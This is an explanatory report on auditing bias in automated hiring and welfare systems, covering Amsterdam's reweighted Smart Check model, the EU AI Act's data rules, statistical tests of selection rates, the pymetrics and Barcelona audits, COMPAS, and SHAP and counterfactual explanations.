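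Cen and Alur doubt that strict rules about the properties of training data would work, since a developer could satisfy most of them and still produce a biased model. They see more value in auditing how a company acquires, cleans and balances its data, which can encourage better habits.

Auditors also cannot tell from data alone why a pattern exists. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain that many causal explanations can fit the same dataset, so researchers also need experiments and expert knowledge. For example, the same low ratings for people with career gaps could reflect lost skills or managers' prejudice.

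### Amsterdam's reweighted data

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its Smart Check model by changing the balance of the training data. The model scored new welfare applications to decide which ones investigators should examine. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes the attempt. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 inputs, such as applicants' assets and whether they had received benefits before. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes.

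The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which its investigators re-examined without consequences for the applicants. The city judged fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

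To correct this, the city reweighted the data, making some records count for more in training and others for less. Suppose a file holds 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled "investigation worthy", and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them with that label. Weighting each of the 40 by 1.25 and each of the 60 by 0.83 makes each set count as 50 records. Weighting the remaining records in the opposite direction balances those too, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions as in this example.

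When the city tested the retrained model, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. The city stated in the Dutch government's algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had warned that balancing the data by nationality would not ensure fair treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

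The city then ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the summer of 2023. The bias reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations rather than fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city ended the pilot in November 2023.

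Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold for investigation too low because the training data contained so many "investigation worthy" cases. That would explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why more of them were Dutch. The journalists could not see individual records, so the city ran their tests for them, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results. The case is still good evidence that a model trained on rebalanced data can pass a test on old applications and then treat groups unequally when new ones arrive, but it doesn't prove that reweighting caused the new bias.

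### Datasets behind language models

The checks described so far assume a file with a row for each person and a column for the outcome. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, so there is no separate label to examine, and most passages don't record their author's race, sex or age. An auditor could search the text for descriptions of older workers, for example, but could read only a tiny fraction of it. Leading developers also rarely disclose all their sources, and a company that sells a résumé screener built on another firm's model may never have seen the training data.

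Even the facts that developers publish can mislead. Cen and Alur give the example of the "knowledge cutoff", roughly the date of the most recent training data. A single date can hide that a model's information is much older on some subjects than on others. They suggest that audits of disclosure could push developers to give more detail. A list of the main sources and of the filters used to exclude text would be more useful for a bias audit than a date.

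Auditors can more easily examine the smaller datasets that providers use to adapt a general model to their product. If a provider trains the model further on 5,000 résumés that recruiters have scored, the auditor can count the résumés from each group, question the recruiters and test for proxies in the usual way. The model may still have biases from the text it was originally trained on, and the auditor has to test the finished model to find them.

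### What European law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make many of these checks compulsory for high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. It applies to the data used for training, validation and testing, and requires providers to manage that data in ways that cover:

- where the data came from, how they collected it and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection
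- how they labelled, cleaned and otherwise prepared it
- their assumptions about what the data measures and represents
- whether they have enough suitable data, and how to address any gaps that prevent compliance
- biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them

The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the people and setting for which the provider intends the system. Recital 67, in the Act's preamble, applies the quality requirement to labels too. The rule on assumptions is most relevant to cases like the US health-care algorithm, because its developers would have had to state their assumption that cost represents need. Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for representativeness and does not itself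 require an independent audit.

These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The new date for hiring tools and the other stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act is 2 December 2027, as National Law Review also reports. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The EU's reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a hiring tool sold before December 2027 could remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

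The 2026 regulation also changed the rules on sensitive data, such as ethnicity and health, which auditors need to compare groups. Under the new Article 4a, providers and deployers may use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias, or sooner if its retention period ends. They may not give other parties access to it, so an outside auditor may have to write tests for the organisation to run, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam.

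### Which of the five faults the data reveals

A data audit of the résumé screener most easily finds the shortage of people over 55, because the auditor only has to count résumés by age, or by graduation date if the file does not record age. The count does not show how much less accurate the model is for older applicants.

The auditor can also find evidence that managers undervalued Black employees. Lower average ratings for Black staff would raise this suspicion, and interviews with managers might strengthen it. To confirm it, the auditor needs a separate measure of performance, just as the health-care researchers needed a separate measure of illness.

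The training data can show whether managers gave lower ratings to people with career gaps. To find out whether the model learned to penalise them, the auditor has to check the model or its outputs.

The audit misses the postcode rule because a programmer wrote it and the model did not learn it from the data. If the file includes postcodes, a proxy test may show that they predict ethnicity, but it cannot show that the program rejects people because of them. The night-shift cut-off is not in the training data either, since the employer chose it when setting up the finished product.

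## Audits of past decisions

The deployer's records show whom a finished system accepts, which can't be seen in the code or the training data. A decision-record audit therefore measures the combined effect of every hand-written rule, learned pattern and setting. The auditor can do it without seeing the model and may find a disparity that nobody suspected, but finding the cause usually takes another kind of audit.

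### From records to a significance test

The auditor starts by collecting every decision from a chosen period, with the job, date, score, cut-off and outcome. The list has to include rejected applicants and anyone a filter removed before scoring. If the résumé screener with five faults logs only the applicants it scores, the list will omit the people its postcode rule turned away, and the audit will not show the rule's effect.

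The auditor then adds each applicant's race, sex, age or disability to the records. Applicants' own answers are the best source, but many people don't give them, and guesses are unreliable. In the US, the Uniform Guidelines require employers to keep records that allow comparisons by race, sex and ethnicity. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC plans to drop that requirement too, and recommends that employers keep the records anyway. The US government's personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its rules for federal hiring (OPM, 2026).

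With the groups attached, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios, then tests whether chance could explain the gap. The usual method is the two-proportion z-test. Write *r*₁ and *r*₂ for the selection rates of two groups with *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants, and *r* for the rate of both groups combined. Then

z = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/√(*r*(1 − *r*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

The denominator is the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if the system passed both groups at the same underlying rate. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, which happens by chance about one time in 20. If a screener passes 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, *r* is 0.51, the denominator is 0.071 and z is 0.18/0.071, or about 2.5.

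The formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small groups. For those, auditors can use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from all the ways the same number of passes could be split between the groups.

### One job or all jobs together

An auditor also has to choose the unit of analysis, which can be a single job, an employer or everyone who used the provider's product. The choice can reverse the result. For example, if an employer uses one screener for two jobs, one group can have the higher selection rate in each job but the lower rate when the jobs are combined.

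| | Group A passes | Group B passes | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

In each job the gap fails the four-fifths rule and z is about 2.9, so chance alone would produce a gap that large only about four times in a thousand. When the two jobs are pooled, the gaps cancel and the screener appears to treat the groups equally, even though it put group A applicants at a disadvantage for job 1.

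Pooling jobs can also create a gap between the sexes that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose job 1 accepts 80% of both men and women, and job 2 accepts 20% of both. If 150 men and 50 women apply for job 1, and 50 men and 150 women apply for job 2, then 130 of the 200 men are accepted but only 70 of the 200 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.54, only because more women applied for the job that was harder to get.

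For hiring, the job is usually the right unit, since applicants compete for a particular job and the employer sets its requirements. But small units make real gaps hard to detect. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women pass for each of ten jobs, z is only 0.9 for each job but 2.8 for all ten together. A stratified test, such as the Mantel–Haenszel test, addresses this by comparing the groups within each job and then combining the differences. It would detect the consistent gap across the ten jobs, and women applying for harder jobs would not distort the result. It would still miss the opposite gaps in the table, so an auditor also needs the separate results for each job.

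### Four million applications screened by pymetrics

The 2020 audit of pymetrics found that the company tested its standard models as it had promised, but did not establish how real applicants fared. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) answered that question using 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, most of them large companies. pymetrics supplied the data under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not veto the findings.

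The researchers had a score between 0 and 1 for each application, which they converted into "recommend" or "do not recommend" at a threshold of 0.5, as pymetrics advised. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average, more than recruiters could read. Some clients used finer categories, and the researchers did not know whom the employers hired.

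Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. Every impact ratio was above 0.8, as an earlier study by pymetrics' own staff had also found. The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only in positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the z-test was significant.

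| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact, uncorrected | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |

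The share of applications is much higher than the share of positions because some of the affected positions drew many applicants. The two lowest rows are easy to confuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives 26% as a share of Black applicants, but in the paper it is a share of their applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the most-selected group's rate, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have been recommended.

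The correction in the table accounts for the false alarms that arise when an auditor runs many tests. Even if no position had a real gap, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 39 of 772 positions. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *m* results by the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, starting with the lowest. It finds the last result, at place *k*, whose probability is no more than 0.05 × *k*/*m*, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. On average, no more than 5% of the accepted results should then be false alarms. The researchers point out that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much in practice, because a regulator might investigate one employer rather than hundreds at a time.

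About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers did not try to infer it. They expect their figures to understate the total harm because they could not count these applicants or test positions where few people had reported their race. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who did not report their race fared differently from those who did.

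There were far fewer gaps by sex than by race, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one. Adverse impact was more common when race and sex were combined, and almost 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of this increase may come from the method, because dividing applicants into more groups tends to raise the highest group's rate by chance, which lowers the other groups' ratios.

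These results don't contradict the 2020 audit. pymetrics had tested its models on past players, and a model can pass that test but still produce a gap among applicants for a particular job. The study did not establish whether this explains its results. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that pymetrics' owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment.

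### The same people rejected everywhere

Because the data covered many employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow individuals across applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Among the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% received none, a figure based on only about 20 people.

Some applicants would be rejected everywhere they applied even if employers decided independently. For example, if four employers each rejected 42% of applicants at random, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected by all four. The researchers calculated a more exact baseline from each position's own rejection rate, which is in effect how often a group of different people, one for each position, would all be rejected. The observed rate was higher than this baseline for every number of applications.

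For 330 days, pymetrics reused an applicant's game results when that person applied to other employers, so models that rewarded similar styles of play would reject the same people. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. An audit of any one employer would miss this pattern because its records don't show whether other employers rejected the same applicants.

The study is less conclusive about whether the shared provider was to blame. Some people may be weaker candidates for almost any job, and independent employers would tend to reject them too. The researchers had no measure of how well applicants could do the jobs. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the rate of universal rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. But the economists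 had designed the applicants to be similarly attractive to employers, which removes one of the main reasons several employers would reject the same person.

In a simulation, pymetrics ran 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and the researchers obtained usable results for 939 people. Each was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every position. But applicants would have needed to apply to 25 plausible positions to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently.

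### Following candidates through several stages

Recruitment usually has several stages, and small gaps multiply from one stage to the next. If women pass each of three stages at 90% of the men's rate, every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the impact ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. An auditor who has records for each stage can see where candidates drop out.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, attempted such an audit at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency. Employers send the agency vacancies, and an analyst searches for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit divided this process into seven stages and examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

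Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlisting results looked quite different when the audit separated them by type of job.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
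| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

For salaries below €15,000 there was no significant difference. Women's profiles were also matched with vacancies whose minimum salary was €1,147 a year lower on average, and a gap in the same direction appeared in 15 of 20 sectors. The agency's analysts chose the matches, so differences in which jobs women applied for cannot directly explain these results.

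Galdón-Clavell presents the contrast as evidence that overall parity can hide inequality, and the breakdown by job type supports that. But the parity was in hiring and most of the gaps were in shortlisting, so the contrast mixes the effect of pooling with the effect of comparing different stages. The hiring figures are also weak because the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions.

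The audit could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the candidates. TalentClue let analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, which profiles the search left out or why an analyst rejected someone. The data contained no skills or work experience, and 24% of records lacked the candidate's gender. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but were absent from the records. They might never have registered, searches might have excluded them, or someone might have removed them when preparing the data. The audit found their absence by comparing the records with official labour statistics. Comparing selection rates would have missed it, because a group with no applicants has no selection rate.

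An audit's findings can also vary widely with the years it covers. The gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting became rarer for everyone.

### When auditors get reduced or anonymised records

Deployers often withhold full records from outside auditors to protect their own secrets or people's privacy. Zaccour and colleagues measured how much less accurate this makes an audit. They used data on 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They trained one model to predict reoffending in the Georgia data and another to predict public health insurance in the New York data, and calculated each model's gap between racial groups on records they had held back from training. They then degraded those records in several ways and repeated the audit.

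For Georgia, the researchers measured the difference between the shares of Black and White people who the model predicted would reoffend. For New York, they averaged the differences in false positive and true positive rates. Each model had a fairly small racial gap, so they also created versions with a large one. The table gives the share of repeated estimates that fell within the 95% confidence interval from the full records, as ranges across both datasets and both gap sizes.

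| What the auditor receives | Estimates within the full-data interval |
|---|---|
| Group totals with a moderate amount of random noise | 100% |
| Group totals with heavy noise | 63–99% |
| 30% of the individual records | 64–72% |
| 3% of the individual records | 18–24% |
| Records with 1% of key values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95% |
| Records with 20% of key values missing for that group | under 1% to 24% |
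| Synthetic records | under 1% to 7% |

With large, complete samples, an estimate outside the interval rarely led an auditor to the wrong conclusion. Small samples were more likely to mislead. When the true difference was 7 percentage points against Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 records and 25% of samples of 500 showed a difference in the opposite direction.

The missing values misled the simulated auditors because they had to run the incomplete records through the model again. Removing a single important input could mislead them for the same reason. If the deployer supplies the model's original outputs alongside the records, deleting inputs for privacy does not change the measured gap.

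Synthetic records did worst. They describe artificial people who statistically resemble the real ones, without reproducing anyone's details. PrivBayes, a widely used generator, produced data in which treatment appeared equal even when the real gap was large, and the other generators also understated the disparities. If a deployer gives an auditor only synthetic data, the bias may therefore already be missing from it.

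Noisy totals worked surprisingly well. Differential privacy adds random amounts to the count in each cell of a table, so that no one can tell from the table whether a particular person is in it. With thousands of records, the noise hardly affects the rates. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only simple totals, without seeing individual records, when it investigated the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection algorithm for childcare allowances in 2021, and its analysis later served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But totals allow only the comparisons that someone chose in advance. An auditor who receives one table of passes and fails by race can't break the results down by job.

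### COMPAS and the choice of measure

Even with full records, two auditors can reach opposite conclusions by measuring different things. The best-known example is the dispute over the COMPAS risk score. In May 2016 ProPublica published an analysis comparing the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were charged with a new crime in the next two years. Among those who were not charged again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

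Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It argued that a rating should mean the same thing for everyone, because a judge sees the rating but doesn't know whether the defendant will be charged again. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants were charged again. These rates are roughly equal, so the ratings were calibrated in a coarse sense.

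Both sets of figures described the same defendants, and both were correct. About 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the White defendants had a new charge within two years. Putting these shares into the earlier formula linking false positive rates to positive predictive value (PPV) reproduces ProPublica's false positive rates to within about one percentage point. If COMPAS had had a PPV of 61% and a false negative rate of 38% for both groups, the formula would still give false positive rates of 41% for Black defendants and 25% for White defendants. No adjustment of the score could have satisfied both sides unless its predictions were perfect.

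Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on auditors' poor access to data. Better data would have helped answer other questions about COMPAS, but it would not have resolved this dispute. That requires deciding whether it is worse for innocent people in one group to face a higher risk of detention, or for the same rating to mean different things for different groups. Both sides may also have relied on biased labels, because the records counted new charges rather than new crimes.

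### Causes, missing outcomes and late discovery

A difference in selection rates does not reveal its cause, and a real fault can produce only a small difference. Suppose the résumé screener passes 60% of applicants without a career gap and 40% of those with one, and that 30% of women and 10% of men have a gap. It then passes 54% of women and 58% of men. The impact ratio is 0.93, and with 1,000 applicants of each sex the difference is not statistically significant (z is 1.8), so the screener passes both tests even though it cuts the chances of applicants with a career gap by a third.

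Auditors often try to isolate unfair treatment by comparing people with the same qualifications. This makes sense if the qualifications are relevant and the employer measures them fairly. If an auditor adjusts for career gaps here, the difference between the sexes disappears, because the screener treats men and women with gaps the same. Adjusting for managers' ratings would similarly hide the undervaluing of Black employees. Auditors who report only adjusted figures can therefore remove the disparity they are looking for, so it is safer to publish the unadjusted rates as well.

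A gap also does not show that the employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell how well the pymetrics models predicted job performance, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well.

Small groups make audit results less certain. If a screener passes 600 of 1,000 applicants from a large group and 13 of 30 from a small one, the impact ratio is 0.72, but z is only 1.8. The result is consistent with either serious bias or none. In Barcelona, the agency shortlisted 3.5% of non-binary candidates, compared with 11.9% of men. That gap was statistically significant, but there were only 285 non-binary records, so the 3.5% represents about ten shortlistings. Galdón-Clavell rightly treats the size of the gap as uncertain. An auditor can get larger numbers by adding more years or employers, but this introduces the pooling problems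 described above.

Error rates are even harder to obtain. Looking only at the people the employer hired gives a partial answer at best, because a screener that rejects excellent older applicants may still be right about every older applicant it accepts. An employer could learn more by interviewing a small random sample of low-scoring applicants, much as the French benefits agency investigated some households at random. It would have to pay for the extra interviews, and an interviewer's opinion is only a substitute for seeing how the applicant performs in the job.

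Finally, records exist only after the system has made decisions about real people. The pymetrics data ends in 2022 and the study appeared in 2026, far too late for a correction to help most of the applicants. Employers can shorten the delay by checking their own records every month. But they may make few decisions for each job in a month, and repeated checks produce more false alarms, just as testing hundreds of positions does.

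### Which of the five faults the records reveal

Past decisions are the best place to find the night-shift cut-off. An auditor who examines each job separately will see that hardly any Hispanic applicants pass for night-shift supervisor, while similar applicants do well for other jobs. Pooling all the employer's jobs will probably hide this pattern. If the records include scores, the auditor can recalculate the result with a cut-off of 60 instead of 85 and confirm that the cut-off is responsible.

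The postcode rule shows up as a low selection rate for one ethnic minority, but only if the records include people whom the rule rejected before scoring. If the records also include postcodes, the auditor may notice that nobody from certain districts has ever passed, which is strong evidence of a rule.

An audit of past decisions would probably find a lower selection rate for Black applicants, but it would not show that the managers' ratings caused it. Checking the scores against later performance can give false reassurance if the same managers also rated that performance.

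The career-gap penalty may lower women's selection rate too little for an auditor to notice, particularly if the postcode rule rejects more men than women. An auditor with the résumés could compare applicants with and without gaps. But the two groups may also differ in experience, so the comparison would not prove that the model penalises the gap itself.

Of these faults, an audit of past decisions is most likely to miss the poor ranking of applicants over 55, because their selection rate can look normal and the records don't show which rejected applicants could have done the job.

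## Audits that use model explanations

Past decisions can show that a screener passes fewer women than men, but they rarely show why. In an explanation audit, the auditor looks for the reason by studying explanations of individual decisions. Attribution scores divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the result. If the system uses a language model, the auditor can also read the reasons the model gives for its answers or examine its internal features. Only examining internal features requires white-box access.

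### How attribution scores work

SHAP, the most common tool for calculating attribution scores, comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It uses Shapley values from game theory, which divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between one applicant's score and the average score.

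An input's contribution can depend on which inputs were added before it, so the method averages over every possible order. Suppose a screener takes 10 points off applicants who have both a career gap and a foreign degree, and nothing off for either alone. Starting from an applicant with neither, adding the gap first changes nothing, and adding the degree then lowers the score by 10 points. In the opposite order, adding the gap lowers the score by 10 points. Averaging the two orders gives each input a contribution of −5.

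For *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*S*)].

The sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in that set. In SHAP, *f*(*S*) is the model's average output for people who share the applicant's values for the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before input *i*, and the second is the change in that average when *i* is added to *S*.

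Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that explain an output by adding up a score for each input, only Shapley values have three properties: the scores add up to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Calculating the values exactly is slow because 20 inputs form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates them from a sample of these sets.

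LIME, an older method, also explains one decision at a time. It creates many altered versions of an application, for instance by deleting some words, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the versions closest to the original, and uses the simple model's coefficients as the explanation. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's weighting rule was a matter of judgement, and worked out the weights that make the same procedure produce Shapley values.

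### A career gap in the score

Suppose the résumé screener with five faults calculates a linear score and subtracts 2 points for a career gap. Equal numbers of women and men apply. 30% of the women and 10% of the men have a gap, so 20% of all applicants do.

For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. With a coefficient of −2 and an average of 0.2, an applicant with a gap (value 1) gets an attribution of −2 × (1 − 0.2) = −1.6, and an applicant without a gap (value 0) gets −2 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.4.

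| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a career gap | 30% | 10% |
| Attribution for an applicant with a gap | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Attribution for an applicant without a gap | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Average attribution | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Average points lost | 0.6 | 0.2 |

A woman with a career gap gets the same explanation as a man with one. The explanation correctly identifies the gap as a reason for the lower score, but doesn't indicate that the penalty is related to sex. The auditor can discover this only by averaging the penalty over all women and over all men, which shows that it lowers women's average score by 0.4 points more than men's.

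An auditor can compute attributions for every applicant and average them by group. Because each applicant's attributions add up to their score, the gaps between two groups' average attributions add up to the gap between their average scores. If women score 3 points lower than men on average, the auditor can list how much of that comes from career gaps, how much from years of experience and so on. The auditor must know each applicant's sex to do this, so an explanation audit needs the same sensitive records as an audit of past decisions.

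### Why attribution scores can mislead

SHAP can split the credit between correlated inputs. Suppose the applicant's file also contains a field for sex, which the model does not use. Under the definition above, the auditor averages over people who share the applicant's known values. Knowing only that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected score by 0.2 points, because women have more gaps. For a woman with a gap, the formula attributes −1.5 points to the gap and −0.1 to her sex. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model penalises women directly.

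Many SHAP calculations avoid this by treating the inputs as independent, a simplification Lundberg and Lee describe. The sex field then gets zero and the gap gets −1.6. But the calculation now includes people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years of experience, and the model's output for them may be meaningless. SHAP can also spread credit among overlapping inputs. If the screener takes half a point off for each of four fields that indicate a career gap, each field gets only −0.4, and an auditor who looks only at the largest attributions may miss the penalty.

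The attribution also depends on the baseline. A gap gets −1.6 when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, and −2 when the same person is compared with an applicant who has no gap. If an auditor compares women only with the average woman, a gap gets −1.4 and the average attribution across all women is zero, so the results no longer show women's disadvantage relative to men. Each figure is correct for its baseline, but an audit report is hard to interpret unless it states which baseline it used.

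Different methods can also give different explanations for the same decision. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found that leading methods often disagreed, and that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met the problem in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, people either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them. If a provider reports results from only one method, the auditor should run another. People can also deliberately produce SHAP explanations that hide a bias, as *IDP-PGFE* (2022), a nuclear fusion paper that uses SHAP, warns.

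Better software could reduce these problems, but it would not help auditors detect a biased target. Suppose the screener correctly predicts that managers would give an applicant a low rating, and SHAP correctly shows which parts of the résumé led to that prediction. That accurate explanation contains no evidence about whether the managers were fair. Similarly, a perfect explanation of the US health-care algorithm would have shown why it predicted low costs for a patient, but not that a patient with low costs could still be seriously ill.

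### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation has the form "you would have passed if...". For an applicant who scored 59 when the pass mark was 60, it might be that she would have passed without her two-year career gap. Applicants can understand this without knowing anything about the model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argued for such explanations in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* in 2018, partly because they help people contest decisions.

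One decision usually has several true counterfactual explanations. An applicant who narrowly failed after losing 2 points for an employment gap might have passed without the gap, or with one more year of experience. An employer that mentions only the experience leaves out the gap. Another applicant who lost the same 2 points but scored 40 was too far below the pass mark for those points to change the result, so "you would have passed without the gap" is false for her.

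Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns the idea into an audit of every decision a screening system makes. The auditor first sorts the inputs into legitimate qualifications and "protected proxies", which include protected attributes and inputs closely tied to them. For each applicant, the audit software then:

1. records the system's score
2. changes the protected proxies to the values of a privileged group, leaving the qualifications alone
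3. runs the system again and subtracts the new score from the original
4. flags the decision if the change moves the applicant across the pass mark

A separate linear model, fitted to the system's scores, estimates how many points each proxy contributed.

Barach had no access to a real hiring product, so the test used two public datasets and models trained for the purpose. One dataset was from the US census, with an income above $50,000 standing in for passing the screen. The other was ProPublica's COMPAS data. The census model was extremely biased, with an impact ratio for women of 0.078. The audit flagged 8.0% of 14,653 census decisions. In 0.90% of decisions, a rejected person would have passed with the privileged values, and Barach calls these people "harmed".

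Barach then ranked all the decisions by the size of the change in score. A reviewer who checked the top 5% would find 55% of the harmed people, compared with 6% for a reviewer who prioritised members of disadvantaged groups.

| Share of harmed people to find | Decisions to review, ranked by change in score | Decisions to review, ranked by group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 32% |
| 80% | 34% | 57% |
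| 90% | 54% | 64% |

These results are less impressive than they look, because Barach used the same re-scoring to rank the decisions and to define who was harmed. An auditor who has re-scored everyone already knows which rejections would become passes, and could review just those 0.90% of decisions.

Barach also ranked decisions by the share of all attribution that came from protected inputs, a shortcut auditors might be tempted to take. The test measures how often a method ranks a flagged decision above an unflagged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ranking by the change in score achieved 0.963, while ranking by share of attribution achieved only 0.265. Protected inputs can make up most of the attribution for someone who was far from passing, and little of it for someone who missed by a point.

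The study also illustrates two of the problems with attribution scores. In Barach's worked example, an applicant scored 28.1 and would have scored 66.3 with the privileged values, about 38 points more. The itemised explanation attributes −9.83 to being female, −7.16 to the age input and −4.52 to race, a total of only −21.5. Barach acknowledges that a linear explanation can fall short for a nonlinear system.

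The second problem is that the baseline in step 2 does not seem to give everyone the most favourable values. If it did, nobody who passed should fail after the change. But only 0.90% of decisions were harmful rejections, so most of the flagged decisions must be passes that became failures. Men's scores were also 7.49 points higher on average than under the baseline. One possible reason is that the study treated people over 40 as the disadvantaged age group, as US employment law does, although older people in census data tend to earn more.

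Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. Barach attributes the remaining disparity to education and working hours, which counted as qualifications but also differ between men and women. The result of such an audit therefore depends heavily on which inputs the auditor counts as legitimate qualifications. If the auditor of the résumé screener counts a career gap as one, this method will find no bias in the gap penalty.

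### The reasons that language models give

An employer that screens résumés with a language model can ask it to explain each decision, and the explanation often reads like a recruiter's notes. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An explanation is faithful if it gives the reasons that influenced the answer. To test this, researchers change one detail of the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions that detail.

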